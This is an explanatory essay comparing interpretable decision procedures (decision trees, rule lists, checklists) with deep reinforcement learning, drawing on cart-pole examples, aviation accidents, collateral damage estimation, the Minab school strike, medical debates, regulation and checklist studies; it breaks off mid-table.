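# Interpretable decision procedures in safety-critical work and the performance gap with deep reinforcement learning

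## Policies, decision trees and deep reinforcement learning

An interpretable decision procedure is a rule for acting that a person can read, carry out and check step by step. Pilots, clinicians and soldiers often work from such procedures, usually checklists, flowcharts or decision trees. In reinforcement learning, a program produces a decision rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting the rule to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the rule. This method has had great success in board games, video games and robotics, but nobody can read the resulting rule off the network. This raises two separate questions: whether operators, the people who carry out or supervise decisions, need steps they can follow, and how much worse, if at all, readable rules perform than neural networks.

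### The cart-pole task

*Cart Pole*, a standard test task in the widely used software library Gymnasium, is a simple example that illustrates the vocabulary. A hinged pole stands upright on a cart, and a program has to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right. The state is the program's information about the situation at one moment. It consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. The two actions are pushing left and pushing right, always with the same force. Every time step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward over the episode, which here is the number of steps the pole stayed up, so the best possible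 return is 500.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two functions for judging a policy. The value function V(s) is the return a program can expect from state s onwards if it follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. When the pole is about to topple to the right, for example, Q might be 450 for a push to the right and 8 for a push to the left. If the program knows the Q-function of the best policy, it can find the right action in any state by choosing the one with the highest Q.

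A learning program has to estimate these numbers. Q-learning does so by correcting the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the newer evidence (the reward plus the best return now expected) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A table could hold the estimates for a handful of states, but cart-pole has infinitely many, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to compute them. Policy gradient methods, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best known, adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

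### The same decision in a tree and in a network

A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no tests on named features that ends in a leaf stating an action. For cart-pole the tree can be tiny. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, used an evolutionary search to find a policy that reaches the full return of 500 with two comparisons. Angles are in radians and angular velocities in radians per second:

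```
pole angle > -0.02 ?
  no  -> push left
  yes -> angular velocity > -0.30 ?
           no  -> push left
           yes -> push right
```

*In Search of Trees* (2024), a paper on finding small trees by exhaustive search, gives [0.013, −0.02, 0.047, 0.025] as one of its starting states. The cart is slightly right of centre and drifting left, while the pole leans 0.047 radians (about 2.7 degrees) to the right and is slowly tipping further. The first answer is yes because 0.047 is greater than −0.02, and the second is yes because 0.025 is greater than −0.30, so the action is to push right. This drives the cart under the pole and swings the pole back. Suppose that a moment later the pole still leans right, at 0.042, but is swinging back at −0.53. The first answer is still yes, but the second is now no, so the action is to push left, which brakes the swing.

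A reader can also see an omission in the tree without running the policy. The tree does not test the cart's position, so it does not respond when the cart drifts towards the end of the track.

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) use a network with two layers of 64 neurons for the same job. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the same four numbers by its own four weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. Each neuron in the second layer does the same with the 64 results from the first. Two final sums score the two actions. A policy network of this shape has 4,610 weights and constants and needs 4,480 multiplications for a single push. A person with a calculator could do them in a day or two and arrive at "left" or "right". But none of the intermediate numbers need correspond to anything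 like "leaning right", so the person would learn little about the reason for the answer. This network is small compared with the one in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also for cart-pole, which has 38,531 parameters. Vos and Verwer found that a tree with four leaves gets close to the best possible return on the task.

### Rule lists, programs and checklists

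The policy of Shahnazari and colleagues was originally a rule list, an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first matching rule determines the action. In their version, each rule consists of one or more threshold comparisons joined by "and", and a fallback action covers any state that no rule matches. The cart-pole policy has one rule plus the fallback.

A programmatic policy is a policy written as readable source code or as a formula. *CDT* (2020) gives a one-line formula for cart-pole that multiplies the pole's angle by a weight, adds the angular velocity, and pushes left if the sum is below zero and right otherwise. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) gives a longer example, written as commented Python code with the help of a language model. That program multiplies the angle by 60, adds smaller terms for the other three numbers and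 for the direction of the last push, and pushes right if the total is positive. It also has special cases for a pole that is close to falling. For the starting state above, the angle contributes 2.82 and the other terms are too small to change the sign, so this program also pushes right. Such code requires more arithmetic than a tree, but each term has a stated purpose.

A checklist is a fixed list of items that an operator performs or confirms at a set moment, such as before take-off or before a surgeon's first incision. Most checklists have few branches or none. They guard against forgetting a step the operator already knows to be right, whereas a policy has to select the right step in each state. Evidence that checklists help therefore does not necessarily show that decision trees would.

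### Readable models and explanations after the fact

There are two ways to make an automated decision intelligible. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an external procedure, usually a later one, that offers insight into a trained model. The cart-pole tree is interpretable in this sense. In a post-hoc explanation, a second method accounts for an opaque model's output after the fact.

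Post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model unchanged, so no performance is lost, but the explanation may be wrong. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. He also describes a system in which one model chooses actions while a second learns to imitate explanations given by human players. Because the second model is trained to sound like those players, its explanations may be plausible without describing how the first model decides.

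Distillation, which trains a simple model such as a decision tree to copy the actions of a neural network (the teacher), can produce either a policy or a post-hoc explanation. If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, and anyone reading it is reading the actual decision procedure. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and will mislead in any state where the two disagree. For an operator who has to check each step, whether the tree chooses the actions matters more than how it was produced.

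### Following one decision and grasping the whole

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can, in reasonable time, take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output. He notes that a tree's simulatability can be judged either by the work needed for a single decision or by the total size of the model.

A balanced decision tree of depth d needs only d tests for any one decision but has 2^d leaves. At depth 10, that is ten tests per decision and 1,023 in the whole tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and found that even on cart-pole, a tree grows far larger than the task needs unless its growth is limited. They could prune their cart-pole tree to six leaves while maintaining its performance. *ORCAID* (2026) prints a tree for another balancing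 task, the pendulum, but omits 204 lines to make it fit. In the part shown, two neighbouring leaves are separated by a threshold at an angular velocity of 0.48. One sets a torque of 0.49 and the other sets −1.41. Either path is easy to follow, but it is hard to see what general statement about the policy would cover both.

So a very deep tree can pass the test for one decision but fail the test for the whole tree. Lipton concludes that trees, rule lists and linear formulas are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. Glanois and colleagues agree, giving the example of a network with only a few hidden neurons. The usual remedy is to limit the tree's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees for this reason, and Vos and Verwer allow at most 16 leaves in their main comparison. The algorithm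 in *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) instead enlarges a tree only when it estimates that doing so would raise the policy's future reward by enough.

Vos and Verwer also trained an in-between case, a 29-node tree for a harder version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down. They say it may be too large to interpret exactly, but its first tests divide the track into left, middle and right, and the subtrees for the two ends are near mirror images. A person could check those parts without checking the middle.

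In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure Lipton's two versions by proxy. They rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, then use the time needed to compute one action for the first version and the code's size in bytes for the second. Which version matters probably depends on the reader. An operator in the middle of a task needs to follow one path, while someone approving the policy beforehand needs to understand the whole policy. Neither version is much use unless the tests concern things a person can observe. For example, a short tree that tests single pixels in a camera image would be easy to execute, but a pilot would learn nothing from it.

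### Measuring the performance gap

The performance gap is the difference in return between a neural policy and an interpretable policy on the same task. Ringer and Tokic report a return of 500 for their cart-pole teacher and 488 for the tree distilled from it, a gap of 12. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the teacher's return was 8,898 and the tree's was 5,023, a gap of 3,875. These two gaps are not directly comparable because each task has its own reward scale. Dividing the tree's return by the teacher's does not solve this problem, because returns can be negative. On the pendulum task, where all returns are negative, dividing the tree's −207 by the teacher's −174 gives 1.19, which wrongly suggests that the tree did better.

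The normalized form of the gap uses a policy that acts at random as the zero point:

(policy return − random return) / (neural return − random return)

A result of 1 means the interpretable policy matches the network, 0 means it is no better than chance, and anything above 1 means it beats the network. Random pushing on cart-pole earns about 22, according to *Control with adaptive Q-learning* (2020), so Ringer and Tokic's tree scores (488 − 22) / (500 − 22), or 0.97. Kohler and colleagues normalize their returns the same way.

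The figure is reliable only if the network in the denominator performs well. Vos and Verwer trained a cart-pole tree that averaged 494, alongside a PPO network that averaged 493 and a DQN that averaged only 306. The same tree scores 1.00 against the PPO network and 1.66 against the DQN. Easy tasks cause another problem, because a limit of 500 steps hides any difference between policies that both reach it. *In Search of Trees* raised the limit to 10,000 steps, and some trees of depth three still kept the pole up to the end. This suggests that small trees can control cart-pole well, but it is little evidence about tasks where good control is hard to achieve at all.

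### Two claims about operators and performance

In the introduction to *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) write that in safety-critical fields such as healthcare and aviation, "human operators must be able to follow step-by-step procedures" or hold machines accountable. They add that interpretable methods, though promising, are "unable to match the performance of Deep RL". The 2020 conference version includes the same introduction.

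The second statement is a judgement on earlier work. The next sentence announces an advance on that work, and the paper reports trees that equal or outperform neural networks, at least before conversion into ordinary yes/no trees. The evidence for the judgement is also weaker than its wording suggests. Silva and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Sarah Finney and colleagues and a 2016 work by Silver. The 2002 paper appeared about a decade before deep Q-networks, so it can report a disappointing result for a tree-based learner but cannot compare one with deep reinforcement learning. It would be a mistake to quote the statement today as a lasting fact about interpretable policies, though it could still turn out to be true of particular tasks.

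The claim about operators does not depend on the claim about performance. Operators might need readable steps even where these lower return considerably, and if the steps don't lower return, using them would be largely justified even if operators didn't need them. To support the claim about operators, Silva and colleagues cite Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* and a 2009 study of a surgical safety checklist by Alex Haynes and colleagues. Both concern lists that people wrote for other people to work through, so they apply to machine-learned policies only by analogy. The "or" in the sentence also allows a weaker requirement, because holding a machine accountable might take only a record that someone can inspect afterwards.

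## Why operators are asked to follow and check each step

Silva and colleagues treat several needs as one when they write that operators must be able to follow step-by-step procedures. An operator may have to carry out the procedure by hand, and a colleague may have to check it. An authority may have to approve it, engineers may want to find its errors before anyone relies on it, and investigators may later have to decide who was responsible. Only some of these needs require a readable model, and tests, logs or a mathematical proof would meet the others as well or better.

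### Working by hand when automation fails

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed began with a few settings simple enough to memorise. Above 10,000 feet, for example, the pilot sets the nose 5 degrees up and the engines to climb thrust. The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with this procedure. The aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

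The need for a readable rule is hard to dispute here, because a pilot cannot work through thousands of multiplications in an emergency, however well tested the network is. But only the fallback has to be readable. The autopilot could be entirely opaque, provided the pilot notices that it has stopped and knows what to do next. The accident also suggests that a short rule helps little if nobody thinks of it under stress, a problem that checklists try to solve.

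### Checks by a second person

In March 2009, a pilot preparing Emirates flight 407 for take-off from Melbourne entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 tonnes into the laptop that calculates take-off settings. The laptop returned settings for the lower weight, the crew missed the mistake in their cross-checks, and the tail struck the runway before the aircraft got into the air.

A more readable formula would probably not have helped, because the formula was right. The second pilot needed a separate source for the weight and a fresh calculation, which any reliable program could have done. Readability becomes useful when the checker disagrees with the result. Two people who reach different leaves of a decision tree can compare their answers test by test until they find where they first differed. With a neural network, they can compare inputs and outputs, but they cannot point to an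 intermediate step that one of them thinks is wrong.

### Approval before use: collateral damage estimation

To estimate the likely harm to civilians from an attack, the US military uses a stepwise rule that people wrote and can apply by hand. The public version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The methodology has since been revised, and the syllabus of the 40-hour course that qualifies analysts cites a July 2024 version (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026).

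The 2015 method starts from five questions. Is the target what the planners think it is? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon? Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Is that excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher command have to decide?

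Analysts answer these by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four they draw a hazard area around the target and look for anything inside it that they have to protect. If they find nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise they go on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon make the hazard area smaller. For guided weapons the rule looks roughly like this:

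```
target positively identified?           no  -> stop
valid under the rules of engagement?    no  -> stop
level 1: anything to protect within
         range of any weapon?           no  -> low, almost any weapon
level 2: of any guided weapon?          no  -> low, guided weapons only
level 3: of the chosen warhead?         no  -> low, that warhead only
level 4: of that warhead with a
         delayed fuze?                  no  -> low, delayed fuze required
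level 5: estimated casualties above
         the cut-off at all times?      no  -> low, perhaps at set hours only

yes -> high, refer upwards
```

Some cases need a level 5 estimate whatever the other answers, among them any building with both military and civilian uses. The estimate at that level is a short multiplication for each affected building:

casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

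The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is and whether the people are indoors. In an invented example, 3,000 square feet of an office building lie in the outer part of the hazard area, and the building holds 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 at night. The day estimate is 3 × 8 × 0.25 = 6. The night estimate is 3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75, which the analyst rounds up to 1. If the cut-off is 5, only the night estimate is below it, so the analyst records a low estimate with the restriction "night attack only". If every estimate exceeds the cut-off, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

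Senior officers first approve the rule, which then determines the level of command that must approve each attack. It matters that senior officers can read the rule because several of its numbers are value judgements. At levels 1 to 3, for instance, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person's chance of a serious wound falls below 10%. A lawyer or commander can object to that figure before anyone uses it. If the same trade-off were spread across a neural network's weights, the person approving it would have to infer it from the network's behaviour.

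The casualty cut-off, for example, was a visible step, so people could debate its removal. Defense Daily reported on a dispute over the Pentagon's 2018 decision to drop it from doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without such a value, commanders lose a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. The department replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated.

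Reading the rule does not show whether its estimates are accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, and the method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. Defense Daily quoted a recommendation to recalibrate the process if it systematically underestimates casualties. Recalibration requires comparing estimates with outcomes, as it would for an opaque model. An authority that only wants to know whether a rule works can rely on tests or, where the required property can be stated exactly, on a proof.

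### The strike on the school in Minab

In a footnote to the 2015 method, the Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. Yet the analyst who estimates the damage only confirms that someone else has identified the target.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Bloomberg later counted at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, though the newsletter's headline goes further than its contents. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the neighbouring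 base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) objected that the school had been on lists of "verified targets".

Under the estimation rule, a target with such a record would pass the tests of identification and validity because it is listed as a military building. It has no civilian use on file, so the analyst has no reason to count the people inside as civilians. The search for things to protect covers the target's surroundings, so it misses the school, which is the target itself. The analyst can follow every step correctly and still reach a disastrous conclusion, and a second analyst who repeated the steps from the same database would get the same answer.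 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point about the people who reviewed the site, who had little reason to doubt that it was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

The causes remain in dispute, partly because most accounts rest on anonymous officials. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime. Semafor's sources agreed. Bloomberg's sources inside the Pentagon review listed outdated intelligence and imagery, deep cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven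 to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated record, but it did not. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

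CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". This is compatible with Bloomberg's account if the warnings came from a system other than Maven, but the public reports leave that unclear. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, emphasizes the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems.

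All these accounts mention bad or outdated information, and none attributes the error to a calculation that nobody could read. Linked databases, a recent photograph and enough time to study it would have helped more than a more interpretable program. A readable rule can include a check on the age of its inputs. Under the 2015 method, for example, an analyst without imagery less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk, but a commander in a hurry can accept it. It is not publicly known whether anyone gave such a warning about the school.

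### Responsibility afterwards

Minab also tests how well people can assign responsibility after a failure. The officials' accounts depend on records such as the old database entry, the analyst's note and the warnings that someone bypassed. Whether or not the model is readable, investigators need logs like these that show who entered, saw, approved or overrode what. If the fault may lie in the rule, a readable model also helps them tell a bad rule from a good rule with bad inputs, and find out who approved the rule. With an opaque model, they can rerun it on the logged inputs and test variations, but they may not find a particular step to blame.

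Logs and readable rules do not make an institution accept responsibility. The Associated Press (2026) found that more than 120 days after the strike on a school in Iran, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be published, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

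### Finding errors before deployment

People can find errors by reading a model, as a well-known case from medicine shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A program that learned from the data produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Following the rule and sending them home could have killed them. The researchers had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they could not see.

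Someone who already suspects the asthma pattern can test for it in a network by changing the entry for asthma and checking whether the predicted risk falls. The readable rule let doctors notice the problem when nobody had thought to test for it. Formal proofs have the same limitation as tests, since someone has to state the property first. Readability is therefore most useful when designers cannot list the dangerous cases in advance.

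### Rudin's case for readable models and London's reply from medicine

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque models. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, she reasons, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

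Rudin also thinks opaque models make ordinary mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, can depend on more than a hundred questionnaire items, and a typing error in one of them may affect a person's parole. With a score made of a few visible items, the prisoner could spot the error. A judge also needs to know which facts are already in the score to avoid counting them twice.

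She considers it largely a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data's features already have a meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. The evidence for this comes from single predictions and may not carry over to policies that act many times in a row. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who offers an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one is.

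The philosopher Alex London reached a different conclusion in the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. London argues that they are right to do so because careful trials show these drugs work, whereas theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be false. He concludes that demanding explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients, and that regulators should instead require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use. He also worries that a readable model may mislead doctors into taking an association for a cause.

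A supporter of Rudin can answer that a drug is a poor analogy for a predictive model, because a tablet is the same in every hospital while a model's accuracy depends on how each hospital records data and treats patients. A trial in one hospital may therefore be weak evidence about another, and the asthma pattern would have held up in any test on data from hospitals with the same habits. London's side can reply that the solution is local trials and continued monitoring, and that reading the model would not show whether it works in the new hospital either. The asthma rule was also accurate as a prediction. The mistake would have been to use a prediction of what happens under current treatment to decide who should get treatment, and a trial that measured patients' outcomes after such decisions might have revealed it.

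The two positions conflict less than they appear to. London objects to giving up accuracy for readability, and Rudin mainly claims that this is seldom necessary. London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well, and Rudin's proposed ban does not apply when the readable one performs much worse. They do disagree about what to do when the tests don't resemble the conditions of use. Rudin's case then seems stronger for rare and dangerous situations, which a trial may never include, and London's for common decisions with outcomes that doctors can count.

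### What current rules require

The main American and European rules on medical software, high-risk AI, aviation and autonomous weapons require different combinations of disclosure, testing, logging and human control, but none requires an interpretable model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest. By law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old, sets out the agency's non-binding interpretation. Developers may use machine learning if they describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, along with relevant information about the individual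 patient. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this criterion because the clinician cannot learn which inputs it considered, how representative its data were or which variables influenced the result. The FDA would regulate such a program as a device and oversee its safety and effectiveness, rather than ban it. Lawyers at Faegre Drinker (2026) conclude that the more a program resembles a black box, the more likely it is to be regulated as a device.

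The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, and it warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are rushed. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a medical device, however simple its rule. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 text drops most of the language that made urgent software automatically fail a separate criterion, but keeps urgency as a factor in judging whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation. The time pressure weakens one argument for readable models in emergencies, because a clinician may have time to follow a short rule but not to question it.

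The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for over-reliance, override its output and stop it. The article mentions "interpretation tools" as one aid, which could include post-hoc explanations of an opaque model. It also generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The Act as passed applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and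 from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the date for a particular system needs checking against the amended text.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explanation in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Engineers and investigators need one kind during development and after an incident, while pilots and controllers need another, in a form and at a time that suit their task. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA built on this work in its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025. Like the concept paper, the notice relies on suitable explanations and on assurance of the data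 and the learning process, and does not restrict designers to readable models.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The department must test such weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use. A neural network could in principle meet these requirements. The directive governs weapon systems, so a program that only drafts target lists for people to approve would probably fall outside most of it.

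## How checklists work and what trials of them found

Federal regulation has long required American airlines to give their pilots a readable, approved set of checks for starting the engines, taking off, landing and handling emergencies. The checks must be designed so that no crew member has to rely on memory.

### The Model 299 and the first cockpit lists

The use of checklists is usually traced to the crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. The aircraft had internal locks that held its control surfaces still while it was parked. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), a board of officers concluded that the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, was still locked at take-off in a slightly nose-up position. The pilot would have noticed little on the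 runway, but in the air the rising speed pushed the nose higher until the wings lost lift. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the problem in time.

The board could not tell whether the crew had forgotten to release the lock, released it only partly, or released it properly and suffered a mechanical fault. A survivor, evidently the co-pilot Donald Putt, later recalled that neither he nor the pilot had unlocked the controls, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*. An item reading "controls unlocked" would have caught a forgotten lock, but a pilot who had pressed the handle halfway could have answered "yes" in good faith. Someone would have had to check that the elevator itself moved to cover all three possibilities.

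Pilots responded to the accident with four short lists, for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing, according to Davoren's brief history. US Air Service aircraft had already carried checklists in 1920, one of which warned pilots not to trust any altitude instrument, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* oversimplifies when it credits the accident with bringing the checklist into existence. The 1920 example comes from *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA that is still one of the most detailed accounts of how crews use these lists.

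### Read-do, do-confirm and challenge-and-response

In a read-do list, which Degani and Wiener call a "do-list", one person reads an item, someone carries it out, and they move to the next, as if following a recipe. The format suits rare tasks that nobody knows by heart, but if an interruption makes the crew skip an item, there is no second pass to catch the omission.

With a do-confirm list, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory, usually in a fixed sweep across the panels, and then reads the list to verify the important settings. The crew misses one of these settings only if they forget it during setup and then fail to catch it when reading the list.

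In challenge-and-response, one pilot reads out an item such as "flaps", both look at the flap setting, and the other pilot states what it is. Most airlines combine this with do-confirm, so the list backs up the crew's memory and the pilots back up each other. Degani and Wiener recommend that the reply give the actual value, such as "flaps 15", rather than "set" or "checked". In one incident report, a tired crew answered "checked and set" while the instruments still showed the speeds for the previous landing, and they noticed only during the take-off run.

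### Why lists are short and where the pauses go

A paper list has no marker showing how far the crew has got, so the pilots have to hold their place in short-term memory, where a radio call can easily displace it. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from research on nuclear power plants that people omit about 1 item in 100 from a list they cannot tick off, and 3 in 1,000 from one they can. If the omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one of n items is

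1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of missing any one. Two airlines that flew the same aircraft, the Boeing 757, had 50 and 13 items respectively to check between engine start and take-off. At p = 0.01, a crew would miss something on 39% of runs through the longer list and 12% of runs through the shorter one. Ticking off the items would cut the first figure to 14%.

This sum alone does not show that the shorter list is safer, because crews never read the 37 items it omits. The airline relies on the aircraft's computer to warn about them. Opponents of short lists point to two crashes in the late 1980s, Northwest flight 255 and Delta flight 1141, in which the crews tried to take off without extending the flaps and the automatic warnings failed. Supporters reply that crews rush or abandon long lists. One airline's list for a short-haul jet had 81 items from engine start to take-off, and short-haul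 pilots may run their lists up to ten times a day.

The timing of a pause matters as much as the length of the list. A captain usually calls for a list at a quiet moment, so the first item is the most likely to get proper attention, and interruptions become more likely as the list goes on. Degani and Wiener therefore advise putting the most critical items first and finishing the taxi list near the gate, far from the runway. The surgical checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, the team can still easily correct certain mistakes, such as preparing to operate on the wrong knee, which is harder to correct after the incision.

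### How airline crews use and skip items

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews from one airline on 72 flights, sitting in a spare cockpit seat, without telling them what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not intend the results as statistics, and they observed only one airline, but the same habits turned up repeatedly.

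At night, some pilots took out the card but recited the list from memory without turning on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot. Pilots reading the challenges often kept their eyes on the card instead of checking the setting, while their colleagues answered at once without looking. Some crews called several items together and then answered them together. With long lists, crews tended to set switches as they read, which turned a do-confirm list into a read-do list and removed the second check. Two of the six crews observed on the Boeing 757 skipped all the lists for the airborne part of a short final leg. In both cases the first officer was flying and did not object.

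A correct reply to a checklist item is therefore weak evidence that anyone looked at the control. On Delta flight 1141, the first officer gave the right reply to the flaps item less than a second after the challenge, although the flaps were not extended. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it as correctly set, because it had been on every previous flight. Legibility does not prevent this error, since the crew could read and understand every line of the checklist, and familiarity contributed to the error.

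### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals, Ontario and Norway

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known medical evidence on checklists, and Silva and colleagues cite it for their claim about operators. The researchers introduced the WHO's 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared patients who had operations before the checklist was introduced with different patients who had them afterwards, and they had no control hospitals.

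The study encouraged hospitals worldwide to adopt the list, and Ontario's policy of universal adoption allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a list with the three months after.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports a randomised trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in two Norwegian hospitals. Surgical departments received the checklist one after another in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. If results were improving everywhere for some other reason, the departments still waiting for the checklist would improve too.

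| Study | Operations without / with the list | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
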